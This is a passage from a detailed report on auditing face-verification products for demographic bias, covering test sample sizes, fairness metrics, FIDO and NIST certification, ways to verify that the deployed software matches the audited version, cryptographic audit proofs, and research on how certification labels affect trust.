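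|---|---|---|
| 3% | Over 99.9% | 81% |
| 6% | 47% | 42% |
| 10% | Under 0.1% | 11% |

(If a laboratory applied the limit to the upper end of the 80% interval instead, the right-hand column would fall to about 56%, 19% and 3%.)

Real tests lie between the two columns. FIDO requires laboratories to vary conditions such as lighting, pose and expression between each person's ten transactions, which makes them less alike. But all ten use the same document, and someone whose document has a bad portrait may fail most of them. If the correlation between a person's transactions is 0.3, the 500 transactions carry about as much information as 135 independent ones. A report that gives the number of transactions but not the number of people therefore makes the test look larger than it was.

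FIDO's aim of keeping false alarms below 5% is reasonable, since a vendor that fails by bad luck may have to pay for another test. But in the right-hand column, a group with a true rate of 3% fails 19% of the time, so false alarms can stay below 5% only if attempts are less alike than the column assumes or the true rate is below 3%.

However, the evaluation misses differences below the benchmark. Suppose the benchmark is 6%, and a product rejects 2% of people overall and 5% of one group. The product passes for that group 82% of the time if attempts are independent and 54% of the time if they are all alike. A larger test would only make the product more likely to pass, because 5% is below the benchmark.

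A larger test does help with groups that are clearly above or below the benchmark. If each person's attempts all have the same result, increasing a group from 50 people to 200 raises the chance that a group with a 3% error rate passes from 81% to 98%. For a group with a 10% error rate, the chance falls from 11% to 2%. The laboratory needs 800 people in total to have 200 in a group that makes up a quarter of the volunteers, compared with FIDO's minimum of 245. A buyer that cares about differences between groups would get more for its money by adding people than by adding transactions from the same people.

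### Comparing many groups at once

An auditor who checks enough groups will find one that looks bad by chance. If 13 independent groups each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 49%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of groups. The agency has about 16 groups (two sexes, five ethnic groups, four age bands, three skin-tone bands and two combinations), so it would allow each a false-alarm chance of about 0.3%. It would then need about 1,350 people from each group instead of 670.

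That correction is stricter than necessary when the groups overlap, as they do here. Fatima and colleagues handled the overlap better in the GSA study, because their resampling kept each person's age, sex, ethnicity and skin tone together. But they used one margin for all of a product's groups, and the smallest groups largely determine its width. For Marmot, the best product, the margin was 4.5 percentage points. If about half the participants were women, chance would move their rejection rate by little more than one point either way. A three-point disadvantage for women would therefore have been very unlikely to arise by chance, but it would have fallen within the margin and not counted as a difference. Separate margins for large and small groups would avoid this.

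An auditor can also begin with a single test of whether any group differs. *On Demographic Bias in Fingerprint Recognition* (2022) describes using analysis of variance for this, starting from the assumption that every group has the same true match rate. This method controls false alarms but does not identify which group has the problem, so the auditor still has to compare groups afterwards.

Testing combinations of characteristics takes many volunteers. FIDO's three age bands, two genders and three skin-tone bands make 18 combinations, and 245 people spread evenly across them leave fewer than 14 in each. If the product rejects none of 14 older women with dark skin, the true rejection rate for that group could still be as high as 19%. The auditor cannot examine every combination with volunteers, so it should choose a few before the test, as the agency did, and recruit extra people for them.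 If a combination that was not on the list looks bad, the auditor should run a second test rather than fail the product on that result.

Labeling people with the wrong group makes real differences between groups harder to detect. Suppose two groups of equal size have rejection rates of 10% and 20%, and a fifth of the people labeled as belonging to each group belong to the other. The measured rates become 12% and 18%, so the gap shrinks from ten percentage points to six, and the auditor needs almost three times as many people to detect it.

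Skin tone is especially prone to this, because volunteers judge their own shade against a printed or on-screen scale, and someone near the boundary between two bands could easily choose either. Measuring skin tone with an instrument reduces the problem, though lighting and the place on the body still affect the reading. ISO/IEC 19795-10 also covers characteristics measured on a continuous scale, such as skin lightness. An auditor can then estimate how the rejection rate changes as skin gets darker, without sorting people into bands. This usually makes better use of a small sample, provided the rate changes fairly smoothly.

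### Summarising differences in one number

A vendor with results for 50 groups will want to advertise one figure. NIST publishes several for each algorithm in its benchmark:

- The worst-to-best ratio divides the highest group error rate by the lowest.
- Worst to geometric mean divides the highest rate by a kind of average that multiplies the rates together and takes the root. A few very high rates affect it less than they affect an ordinary average.
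- The Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality, measures how much the rates differ across all pairs of groups. It is 0 when all groups have the same rate and approaches 1 when one group has all the errors.

A fixed benchmark such as FIDO's requires only that each group's rate be low enough. The three products below are hypothetical. Each is tested on four groups of equal size against a benchmark of 1%.

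| Product | Rejection rates in the four groups | Worst to best | Worst to geometric mean | Gini | Worst to ordinary average (NIST limit: 1.25) | Fixed benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.4% | 4.0 | 2.83 | 0.32 | 2.29, fail | Pass |
| E | 0.1%, 0.4%, 0.4%, 0.4% | 4.0 | 1.41 | 0.17 | 1.23, pass | Pass |
| F | 2%, 2%, 2%, 3% | 1.5 | 1.36 | 0.08 | 1.33, fail | Fail |

Product D is at least as good as E for every group, but D fails NIST's 25% limit and E passes. A vendor could therefore get D to pass by making it worse for two groups. E passes because its badly served groups make up so much of the population that they pull the average up towards their own rate. A group that makes up at least 80% of users can never break the limit, however much worse the product works for that group than for everyone else.

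The worst-to-best ratio has the opposite weakness. It ignores the groups in between, so it is 4.0 for both D and E. *Sum of Group Error Differences* (2024) similarly reports simulations in which existing measures ranked systems correctly when one group was at a disadvantage, but had limitations when several were. Product F gets the best score on all three of NIST's measures listed above, although it is the worst choice for every group.

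Chance also inflates the worst-to-best ratio. If ten groups of 1,000 people all have a true rejection rate of 0.6%, the product will typically reject about ten people in the worst group and three in the best, a ratio of more than 3 with no real difference between the groups. If one group has no errors, the ratio is undefined, and so is the ratio to the geometric mean. In a presentation on measures for ISO/IEC 19795-10, Howard (2022) listed this as an unsolved problem.

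Some researchers merge false matches and false rejections into one score. *Comprehensive Equity Index (CEI)* (2024) describes the Fairness Discrepancy Rate, which combines the largest gap between groups in each of the two errors. Fatima and colleagues note that other researchers found a scaling problem with it. False match rates are so small that a tenfold gap, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, is a difference of only 0.09 percentage points. A modest gap in false rejections, from 0.6% to 1.2%, is almost seven times as large. The researchers who found the problem proposed a replacement based on the Gini coefficient. Shutting a group out and leaving it open to impersonation need different remedies, but a merged score still does not show which is happening.

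The auditor should therefore publish each group's error rates, with their margins of error and the number of people tested. A summary figure can help readers find the worst products in a long list, but it should not determine which products pass.

### Whether products can meet the 25% limit

NIST's benchmark uses enough photographs to measure false matches in small groups, and the results suggest that face matchers are far from the limit. Grother shows results for pairs of men aged 20 to 35 who were born in the same country. They come from one algorithm, made by the company Innovatrics, at a single threshold that gives an overall false match rate of 0.00003, or about 1 in 33,000.

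| Country of birth | False match rate | Compared with the overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | 1 in 24,000 | 1.4 times |
| Mexico | 1 in 2,600 | 13 times |
| Vietnam | 1 in 1,600 | 21 times |
| Ghana | 1 in 1,550 | 22 times |

Even the Polish men exceed the overall rate by more than 25%, partly because their rate comes only from demographically similar pairs. *Fairness in Biometrics* (2020) leaves pairs from different groups out of its measure because they produce far fewer false matches. Including such pairs in the baseline can be misleading. Suppose two equally large groups have the same false match rate, and no one in either group ever matches anyone in the other. Half of all random pairs are mixed, so the overall rate is half the rate within each group. Each group's rate is then 100% higher than the overall rate, even though the two groups have the same rate.

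The gap is smaller against a fairer baseline, the average of the four rates in the table, which is about 1 in 2,400. Ghana's rate is 52% above that average and Vietnam's is 47% above it, so both still fail. Poland's rate is one-fifteenth of Ghana's.

Adding women and other ages makes the range much wider. Grother gives a false match rate of 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65 with the same algorithm and threshold. If a woman from that group tried the stolen documents of 50 others, and the document and liveness checks did not stop her, the matcher would have about an even chance of accepting her at least once. For Polish men aged 20 to 35, this second chart gives 1 in 16,000 instead of the earlier 1 in 24,000. Grother does not explain the change, which may come from a different selection of pairs. Two measurements of the same group with the same software therefore differ by about 50%, twice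 the gap that the rule is meant to control.

Innovatrics is not unusual. Paravision's *A Critical Choice*, a vendor's undated article, reproduces NIST's figures for 25 algorithms that rank best on false rejections. Their false match rates in the worst group ranged from 1 in 1,160, for Paravision's own product, to 1 in 48, with a median of about 1 in 105. For 24 of the 25, the worst group was West African women aged 65 and over. Paravision chose a measure on which it leads, and newer algorithms may do better. But with an overall rate of 0.00003, the 25% limit would be about 1 in 27,000, and even Paravision's rate in the worst group was 23 times that limit.

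The Gini coefficient can be used to check the 25% limit without relying on the overall error rate. If no group's error rate is more than 1.25 times the average of the groups, the coefficient cannot exceed about 0.2. It reaches that value only if a fifth of the groups have no errors and the rest all have the same rate. Paravision reports that the lowest coefficient for false matches in NIST's table was 0.38. On the usual definition of the coefficient, no algorithm in that table could have met the 25% limit across NIST's 50 combinations of region, age and sex, even if the baseline used pairs of people from the same group.

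False rejections (false non-matches) differ much less between groups than false matches do. Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*, from July 2022, reports the ratio of the worst group's error rate to the geometric mean across groups. For false non-matches, the ratio was between 1 and 2 for almost every algorithm, but for false matches it ranged from about 6 to more than 300. Corsight's algorithm, for example, scored 1.01 on false non-matches and 20.63 on false matches. NIST's table compares false non-matches only by region of birth, so it would not show a gap between age groups.

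It is therefore practical to test whether a matcher meets the 25% limit for false matches, but that limit is very hard to meet. Some matchers can probably meet the limit for false rejections, but a test with volunteers can hardly prove it.

A service can still report a pass on false matches by using broad groups, such as all women, because the average for a broad group can hide very high or low rates within it. If men and women are equally numerous, women's false match rate can be 1.67 times men's before it reaches the limit of 25% above the average. A group that makes up a fifth of the population can have a rate 1.33 times everyone else's. NIST's table includes each algorithm's ratio of women to men and of people over 65 to those aged 20 to 35, so an auditor can check these for free before commissioning a test. If a service claims to meet the limit, the auditor should ask which groups it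 used, which strangers it paired and how many people were in the smallest group.

For a deployer worried about impersonation, a maximum false match rate for each group is more useful than a ratio. Grother advises finding out who falsely matches whom, raising the threshold to control false matches, and avoiding algorithms whose rates vary widely. At the threshold in his charts, the rate is about 6 in 10,000 for young Ghanaian men and more than 100 in 10,000 for older Nigerian women. A threshold high enough to bring the second group down to 1 in 10,000 would also reject more legitimate users from every group. The laboratory should therefore set the threshold from the stored photographs before it recruits volunteers to measure how many people the product turns away.

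## Proving that the audited system is the one in use

A test result applies only to the software, settings and conditions that the laboratory tested. The benefits agency might have a report of excellent results for face matcher 7.3 at a threshold of 0.40, while its app runs version 7.1, or runs 7.3 at 0.50. This can happen without anyone lying, because vendors update their products, customers change settings, and sales staff quote whichever result looks best. The agency has to check how good the result is and whether the tested version, settings and conditions match those its applicants will use.

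### What each kind of evidence rules out

A vendor can offer anything from a sentence on its website to records of real use that an auditor has re-checked.

| Evidence | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's own statement | Nothing, although the vendor may be liable if it is false | Everything |
| A letter from a laboratory | That no outsider has ever tested the product | Often the version, the threshold, the number of people tested and any earlier failures |
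| An entry in a certification registry | That the vendor invented the certificate, or that it has expired | The threshold, the results for each group, and whether customers run the version named |
| An entry in a public benchmark, such as NIST's | That the vendor chose the test photos or altered the figures | Document and liveness checks, and whether the product contains the algorithm tested |
| A full published report | That the vendor quoted only the flattering figures from that test | Other tests, and changes since |
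| Re-checked records of real use | That most customers get different software or settings from those tested | Which rejected applicants were legitimate |

The rows are ordered roughly from the easiest evidence to fake to the hardest, but a buyer needs more than the evidence in the last row. For example, records of real use provide little information about false matches, which a large benchmark can measure for each group.

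To re-check records, the auditor draws a random sample of past transactions, runs the stored images through the software that the laboratory tested, and compares the new similarity scores with the recorded ones. If 2% of transactions went through different software, a sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one. The auditor should compare scores as well as decisions, because two versions will usually agree on whether to accept someone. A deployer that normally deletes images after each check would have to keep a small sample of them with its users' consent.

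### Login.gov's missing assurance level

Customers of Login.gov, GSA's sign-in service, relied on the weakest evidence in the table. Under NIST's guidelines, users at identity assurance level 1 (IAL1) simply state who they are, so a service approved only for that level may not verify users for an application that needs level 2 (IAL2). In 2023, GSA's inspector general reported in *GSA Misled Customers on Login.gov's Compliance with Digital Identity Standards* that GSA had known Login.gov did not comply with the guidelines and had misled its customer agencies by not telling them. The inspector general blamed a lack of management controls, which let a "hands-off culture" continue, as quoted in MeriTalk's *GSA Officials Misled Federal Agencies on Login.gov Compliance*.

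Sonny Hashmi, who ran the responsible division of GSA, told MeriTalk that the agency had found the misstatements itself in early 2022 and immediately referred them to the inspector general. The inspector general's summary supports his account, since the evaluation began in April 2022 after a notice from GSA's lawyers.

The problem continued after the report. GAO's *Identity Verification* (2024), from the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, found in October 2024 that GSA still needed to address NIST's guidance. A pilot was under way, and GAO wanted GSA to plan how to learn from it. A month later, TIGTA (2024), the inspector general for the US tax service, described Login.gov as lacking IAL2 certification. As of June 2023, the tax service used Login.gov for two applications that needed only IAL1. Login.gov's status may have changed since, so an agency considering it should look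 for a current certificate and check which level it covers.

Login.gov's customers did not need a laboratory to discover the problem. They could have asked for an independent assessment against IAL2.

### How a true result can mislead

A vendor may submit a special version, such as a slower and more accurate matcher than its customers get. If the product runs on the vendor's own servers, the vendor could also recognise the auditor's account and treat it differently. A recent example comes from advertising. In 2025 Reuters reported that Meta had tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, run the same searches itself and deleted what it found. The regulators' searches were genuine, but the results made Meta's advertising look cleaner than it was. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model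 Providers*, cite this case and calculate how little a company has to change to pass an audit:

answers to change ≥ (true gap − permitted gap) × number of people in the smaller group

In their example, an auditor tests 400 people, 200 from each group, and finds a gap one percentage point over the limit. Changing two answers is enough to bring it within the limit. In an audit the size of the agency's, with 670 people in each of two groups, a vendor could make a product with a five-point gap appear to meet a three-point limit by changing 14 answers.

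The simplest safeguard is to give the laboratory sole control of the software, as FIDO requires for software-only products, so that the vendor cannot touch the answers. If the software has to stay on the vendor's servers, the auditor can resubmit some of the image pairs through an ordinary customer's account. When the vendor has changed m of n answers and cannot tell which pairs the auditor will resubmit, k spot checks catch it with probability:

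1 − (1 − m/n)^k

If 14 of 1,340 answers have changed, 50 spot checks have a 41% chance of finding at least one, and 200 have an 88% chance. Spot checks work for a matcher that accepts uploaded images, but not for a complete app, which should block stored images as an injection attack. To test an app, the auditor can send volunteers as ordinary applicants, at times the vendor does not know. About 70 volunteers are enough to detect a rise in the rejection rate from 10% in the laboratory to 20% in use. Detecting a smaller difference takes more volunteers.

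A changed threshold is harder to spot because the software is the same. In the invented table near the start, the matcher wrongly rejects 0.8% of legitimate users at a threshold of 0.40 and accepts 1 in 100,000 strangers at 0.50. A vendor could truthfully quote both figures, although no single threshold achieves both. The report should give every error rate at one stated threshold, and the deployer's contract should fix that threshold.

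A matcher can also do well because its developers trained it on the test photos. NIST prevents this by never giving developers its photos. FIDO's requirements forbid vendors to keep volunteers' images, but the certification policy of the FIDO Alliance (2023) lets a laboratory give biometric data to the vendor under an agreement between them. A buyer should ask whether the laboratory shared any data. If it did, the next test needs new volunteers.

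Unpublished failures can make a bad product look good. If a group has a true rejection rate of 10% in FIDO's optional test, and each person's attempts all end the same way, the group has an 11% chance of passing. A vendor that repeats the test five times, with new volunteers each time, has a 44% chance of at least one pass for that group. The remedy is to register tests in advance, as in the ten agencies' arrangement. FIDO does part of this by requiring its laboratories to submit a test plan for approval before testing, but it tells only the chosen laboratory about an application, and its programme reports give totals without naming vendors. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a certified product passed on the first test or the fifth.

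Finally, the vendor may update the product during or after the test. Godinot and colleagues mention a 2020 study of political polarisation on Facebook during which the company changed its algorithm without notice.

Version numbers help to detect updates, but a vendor can change the software without changing the number. A cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from a file, is more reliable because changing even one character of the file produces a different string. The laboratory can hash the program, the trained network and the settings file, and print the hashes in its report. A deployer that runs the software on its own computers can then recalculate the hashes and compare them. The vendor should have to explain any mismatch, though the cause may be a harmless repair.

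Hashes do not help much when the product runs on the vendor's servers, because the deployer cannot see the files. The deployer can instead keep a few hundred image pairs, with the subjects' consent, and submit them every month. If the similarity scores change noticeably, the vendor has probably changed the matcher. If the scores stay the same but some decisions change, the vendor has moved the threshold. Some products return only a pass or a fail, so the contract has to give the deployer access to the scores.

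### Two FIDO certificates, field by field

The registry of the FIDO Alliance contains these two entries for face verification.

| Field | iProov | Candour | How to read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Dynamic Liveness 9.0.3 | Candour-Biometrics 1.4.0, with separate version numbers for its five parts | Compare it with the version in use |
| Component | Face verification | Face verification | The certificate does not cover the document check |
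| Requirements | Version 4.0 | Version 4.0 | FIDO has since published version 4.1 |
| Level | Level 1, Reference Type 1 | Level 1, Reference Type 1 | Level 1 is the less demanding level |
| Laboratory | Ingenium Biometrics | TÜV Informationstechnik | Different laboratories used different volunteers |
| False accept rate | 0.021% | 0.00% | The entry gives no number of comparisons |
| False reject rate | 0.14% | 4.40% | The entry gives no number of people |
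| Attacks accepted | 0.00% | 1.76% | This covers masks, photos and replayed videos |
| Certificate number | Not shown | IDV100020241213001 | The number contains the date of issue, 13 December 2024 |
| Expiry | 24 January 2028 | 24 January 2028 | See below |

Neither entry gives the threshold or any result by age, sex or skin tone. The certificate is also worth requesting, because FIDO's policy requires it to include the date of the laboratory's evaluation and the test environment. The policy does not require it to include results for these groups.

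The percentages hint at the size of the tests. Candour's 4.40% is exactly 11 rejections in 250 transactions, and 250 is the number in the smallest permitted test, where 25 people make ten transactions each. Even if all 250 were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 2% and 8%. The 11 rejections might also come from only two people with bad document portraits. iProov's 0.14% must come from a larger test, because one rejection in 250 would be 0.4%. It would fit one rejection in 700 transactions, so Ingenium probably tested about 70 people or more. The entries suggest that iProov rejects fewer legitimate users than Candour, but they are poor evidence of a 31-fold difference.

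The false accept rates are even easier to misread. Candour's zero is lower than iProov's 0.021%, but it probably rests on less evidence. If it comes from only 25 people, the true rate could be as high as about 0.5%.

The registry's expiry dates do not seem to match FIDO's policy, which sets expiry at three years from the date of issue. Under that policy, Candour's certificate should run out in December 2027, six weeks earlier than the registry shows. The FIDO Alliance announced iProov's certificate in May 2024, so it should run out in May 2027. FIDO may have reissued both on 24 January 2025, but the registry entries give no reason for the dates. An agency that needs a valid certificate throughout 2027 should ask FIDO which date applies.

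FIDO's registry may not be complete. Biometric Update reported in October 2025 that Aware had earned a face-verification certificate, but at the end of May 2026 the registry still listed only iProov and Candour. The certificate may be confidential, which FIDO allows, or the list may be out of date. A buyer can check by asking Aware for its certificate number and asking FIDO to confirm it.

FIDO's other programmes certify different things. In April 2026 Veriff (2026) announced a "global certification" for its automated identity check. The certificate comes from FIDO's document authenticity programme, and the tests covered 19 document types from 12 countries, according to Mobile ID World's *Veriff's Smartphone-Based IDV Earns FIDO DocAuth Certification Across 12 Countries*. The benefits agency would need the list of document types to see whether it includes its own state's driving licence.

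### Updates, expiry and withdrawal

A FIDO face-verification certificate lasts three years. The vendor and laboratory then have a six-month grace period to complete a new certification, so a buyer could be relying on a test more than three years old. Under the policy, expiry is also a reason to revoke a certificate, so its status during the grace period is unclear.

FIDO does not require a new test after every update. After a "significant" software update, or if someone finds a vulnerability, the vendor must send FIDO an analysis of the impact. FIDO then decides whether the change is harmless, needs a limited re-assessment or needs a new certification. A limited re-assessment does not extend the expiry date. The policy does not define "significant", so the vendor first decides whether its own update is significant enough to report.

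FIDO's programme for sign-in devices is more specific. If a major software change affects matching, the laboratory must repeat the test on the images it collected before, as long as the vendor has not received them. The face-verification programme has no equivalent rule, so a vendor could retrain its matcher, judge the update insignificant and keep its certificate. The new matcher might be more accurate on average but less accurate for older women, and nobody could tell this from the old certificate or the new software.

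Refusing all updates is also unsafe. Grother warns of the risk of using old algorithms and urges buyers to write regular upgrades into their contracts. In his example, two products from 2014 failed to match a pair of photos that products from 2024 and 2025 matched strongly. The agency should therefore accept updates but require notice of each one, a new hash, and a re-run of the laboratory's stored comparisons for every group. The re-run takes days rather than months because it requires no volunteers. Changes to the camera instructions or the liveness check still need to be tested with real people, because the re-run does not cover them.

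A vendor can also get a "derivative" certificate for a new product built on a certified one. The vendor declares that it has not altered, extended or removed anything the laboratory tested, and FIDO reviews the declaration. The new product then gets its own certificate and can have its own registry entry, though no laboratory has tested it separately. A buyer should ask whether a certificate is original or derivative.

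FIDO can suspend a certificate if it learns of a problem. It gives the vendor at least 30 days' notice, and revokes the certificate if the suspension lasts more than 180 days. It removes a suspended product from its public list but does not announce the suspension. A customer who checked the list before signing a contract could therefore use the product for months without knowing it had been suspended. Deployers should check the list regularly and require vendors to report any suspension within a few days.

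### Cryptographic proofs of an audit

All these safeguards require the vendor to hand over its software or the buyer to trust the vendor's records. Some researchers are trying to avoid both with zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. An audit of this kind has three steps:

1. The vendor publishes a commitment to its model, a short string that reveals nothing about the model but prevents the vendor from later substituting another one.
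2. The vendor runs the model on test data and produces a proof that the committed model gave results within the permitted gap. The auditor checks the proof without seeing the model.
3. When a customer uses the service, the vendor proves that the decision came from the same committed model.

*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) attaches a proof to each decision. The proof shows that the decision would have been the same if the person's sex or race had been different, even if their other details had differed slightly. On a set of German credit records, each proof took 1.17 minutes on average. The method works only on small neural networks. More fundamentally, it is unsuitable for face matching because skin tone in a photograph is part of the face, not a separate entry that the calculation can change, as sex or race may be in a loan application.

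Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024), in *OATH*, cut the waiting time by doing most of the work later. The customer and the vendor sign each request and answer, and the customer sends the auditor a sealed fingerprint of both, which takes about a quarter of a second. The vendor later proves the gap between groups across all recorded requests. The auditor picks ν of them at random from each group, and the vendor must prove that the committed model produced those answers and that nobody has altered the records. If the vendor has distorted the gap by ε, the chance of catching it is at least:

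1 − (1 − ε/2)^ν

With 3,800 requests from each group, a vendor that hides one percentage point has about a 5 in a billion chance of escaping.

The later audit took about 83 minutes for a simple statistical model. For a neural network with 42.5 million parameters (the numbers a network learns in training), Franzese and colleagues estimate just under ten seconds per customer request. *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) puts the total for a network of only 62,000 parameters at 343,000 seconds, or about four days. The two estimates are hard to compare because the first spreads the time over all requests. The method proposed in *FairZK* took 343 seconds for a network with 47 million parameters. It is fast because it uses no test cases. It calculates a limit on the gap from the model's parameters and from average differences between the groups, such as census figures on income, but nobody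 publishes comparable averages for selfies.

OATH has problems besides cost when used for identity verification. Its standard measure compares how often each group gets a favourable decision. If impostors use stolen documents from one group more often, a perfect system would reject that group more often and appear unfair. Comparing error rates instead would require knowing which applicants were impostors. OATH also requires data on each user's group, which many deployers do not record. Finally, it makes the model fair by giving each group its own threshold, but NIST's guidelines require one threshold for everyone.

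A valid proof can also mislead if the vendor knows the test data in advance. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) built models that passed such audits and then performed far worse on fresh data from the same source. The cryptography worked correctly, proving that the models performed well on the audit data. They examined nine published schemes and judged six at least partly vulnerable, while FairProof and OATH were among the three that resisted the attacks. They recommend testing on data that is independent of both the model and its training data.

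Fresh data can still be unrepresentative. A proof that a calculation was correct for a given set of images cannot show that the people in them resemble the agency's applicants, used the same kinds of phone in similar light, or reported their skin tone accurately.

Godinot and colleagues use cryptography for a more limited purpose, to hide which test items count. The vendor answers a large pool of items and locks in its answers. The auditor then reads a sample of them, using a technique that prevents the vendor from learning which ones were read. Each lookup takes about a millisecond for a small pool. To be fairly sure of passing, the vendor must falsify answers across the whole pool, which leaves more false answers for spot checks to catch. In calculations for three datasets, on credit, criminal justice and hate speech, this often roughly doubled the chance of catching the vendor.

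The gain has limits. When the smaller group made up only 8% of the pool, the chance of detection stayed very low even with 50 spot checks. The calculations also assume that the vendor wants an 80% chance of passing. A vendor willing to accept a 50% chance would have to falsify about the same share of answers as in an ordinary audit, so the spot checks would catch it no more often than they would there.

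Cryptographic audits are not ready for procurement contracts. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) describes them as intrusive, technically restrictive and yet to be adopted. But a laboratory can still use one part of them, the commitment. It can require the vendor to deposit a hash of its software and settings before anyone recruits volunteers or chooses photographs, and then test only software that matches the hash. This prevents the vendor from tailoring the product to the test data, and the deployer can use the same hash to check that it receives the version tested.

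## What a certificate tells users and business customers

Few people who see a certificate will check it by comparing hashes or re-running image pairs. An applicant for benefits may notice a badge beside the camera instructions, and a buyer at a bank may see a row of logos in a sales presentation. What they can learn from a badge or logo depends on how hard it is for a bad product to get certified and whether they know what the certificate covers.

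### When a certificate carries information

Suppose a buyer is looking at 100 products and believes that half of them are good. All 100 take a test that 90% of good products pass. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the chance that a certified product is good:

P(good | certified) = P(certified | good) × P(good) ÷ P(certified)

| Share of bad products that pass | Good products certified | Bad products certified | Chance that a certified product is good | Chance that an uncertified product is good |
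|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 45 | 10 | 82% | 11% |
| 80% | 45 | 40 | 53% | 33% |

A certificate is evidence that a product is good only if good products get it more often than bad ones do. If good products pass two tests equally easily, the buyer learns more from the one that bad products fail more often.

Passing a strict test is weaker evidence if the vendor can retake it and publish only the success. In the earlier calculation for FIDO's optional evaluation, a group with a true rejection rate of 3% had an 81% chance of passing, and a group with a rate of 10% had an 11% chance. If the two rates are equally likely before the test, a pass on a single attempt makes it 88% likely that the true rate is 3%. If the vendor can try five times and publish only the success, that probability falls to 69%.

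The table's figures also hold only if every vendor takes the test. When certification is voluntary, bad vendors may be more likely to apply because they have more need to reassure customers, a problem economists call adverse selection. Suppose 60% of bad vendors apply but only 20% of good ones. With the lenient test, 24 bad products and nine good ones get certificates, so a certified product has only a 27% chance of being good, and a buyer would do better to choose an uncertified one. With the strict test, the chance is still only 60%.

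The scope of a certificate matters for the same reason. If a product is just as likely to pass a liveness test whether or not it treats groups equally, a pass should not change anyone's opinion about whether it does.

### Privacy seals that attracted the wrong websites

Adverse selection seems to have happened with the privacy seals that websites displayed in the early 2000s. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, compared sites with and without seals among roughly half a million of the most popular sites. Edelman measured trustworthiness using data from SiteAdvisor, whose software gave each site a fresh email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed the site's downloads on a virtual computer to look for spyware.

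| Seal | Sites with the seal | Untrustworthy | Share | Share among sites without the seal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 924 | 50 | 5.4% | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine | 287 | 3 | 1.0% | 2.5% |

Sites with the best-known seal, TRUSTe's, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The association was weaker but still statistically significant when Edelman compared only sites that had forms or downloads. He made this comparison because sites with the seal may have had more forms and downloads, and so more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

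Edelman blames lax checks. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' descriptions of their own practices. It charged certified sites up to $7,999 a year and earned no such fee from a site it turned away. It had revoked two certificates in ten years, and after 3,416 complaints from users since 2003 it had not required a single member to change anything. The earliest members were reputable companies, and later ones could borrow their good name. SiteAdvisor's data showed no untrustworthy sites among the 28 that had the seal in January 1998, but 3.4% among the 1,554 that had it in January 2006. (This assumes that the sites had not changed their behaviour in between.)

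TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion, replying that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. The second point is fair, because certification can improve products as well as select them. But 12% is a low failure rate. If half the applicants were bad and all the good ones passed, 76% of the bad ones would also have passed.

A better defence is that SiteAdvisor tested for things TRUSTe's rules did not cover. A site could send its users hundreds of emails a week and still qualify for the seal. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, argues that users took the seal as a general sign of good conduct, which would mean they misunderstood its scope.

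BBBOnLine was stricter, requiring applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Its members look better than average, but the evidence is weak. If the seal carried no information, a group of 287 sites would still include three or fewer bad ones about 7% of the time. In the comparison limited to sites with forms or downloads, the printed table shows a negative effect for BBBOnLine, which contradicts the text and may be a misprint. Strictness also had drawbacks. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applications, reported only 631 certificates, and later closed the programme to new applicants.

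A certifier that depends on fees may not want to be very accurate. *Two-Sided Reputation in Certification Markets* presents a model in which a monopoly certifier can earn the most with a moderate reputation for accuracy, because greater accuracy attracts good sellers but sometimes drives bad ones away. Competition between certifiers reduces this problem if each seller buys one certificate, but can make it worse if sellers buy several, as identity-verification vendors can.

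No comparable study of identity-verification certificates seems to exist. The problem is probably milder for these certificates, since laboratories test the products instead of reading questionnaires, and large customers give good vendors a reason to apply. But a buyer cannot assume that certified products are better than uncertified ones without seeing error rates for both.

### How people react to labels on AI systems

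Labels can raise trust even when they carry little information. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) asked 302 people, representative of the Swiss population by age and gender, to rate imagined AI systems. The participants then read about an existing Swiss label for digital services and rated the same systems again with the label. In *Beyond Black Boxes*, de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) compared separate groups who saw an invented system with or without an invented label. In the first two of their three experiments, the system decided which job applicants to interview.

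| Experiment | People | Change in trust | Change in willingness to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scharowski and colleagues, high stakes (such as hiring) | 302 | From 49 to 58 out of 100 | From 53 to 61 |
| Scharowski and colleagues, low stakes (such as music) | The same 302 | From 67 to 73 | From 72 to 76 |
| de Almeida and colleagues, first | 128 | Up 0.95 on a 7-point scale | Up 1.10 |
| de Almeida and colleagues, second, plain label | 232 across all versions | Up 2.06 | Up 2.21 |
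| de Almeida and colleagues, second, detailed label | As above | Up 2.63 | Up 2.46 |
| de Almeida and colleagues, third | 846 | Up 0.77 | Up 0.55 |

(For de Almeida and colleagues, trust here means belief in the system's competence.)

The last row is the best guide to the size of the effect. The first two of these experiments recruited mostly young adults in Germany through social media and direct messages, while the third used a representative British sample. The Swiss participants could easily guess what the researchers expected, because they rated everything both before and after seeing the label. The label's owner also paid a small part of that study's costs.

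The detailed label in the second experiment added only the names of seven principles from an EU expert group. It gave no evidence of how well the system worked, yet people trusted it more than the plain label. In the third experiment, people who had seen a labelled system trusted an unlabelled one less. The researchers had explicitly told them that the second system had no label, which a real vendor is unlikely to do. But if the effect holds in practice, a good product without a certificate will lose customers to a worse product with one.

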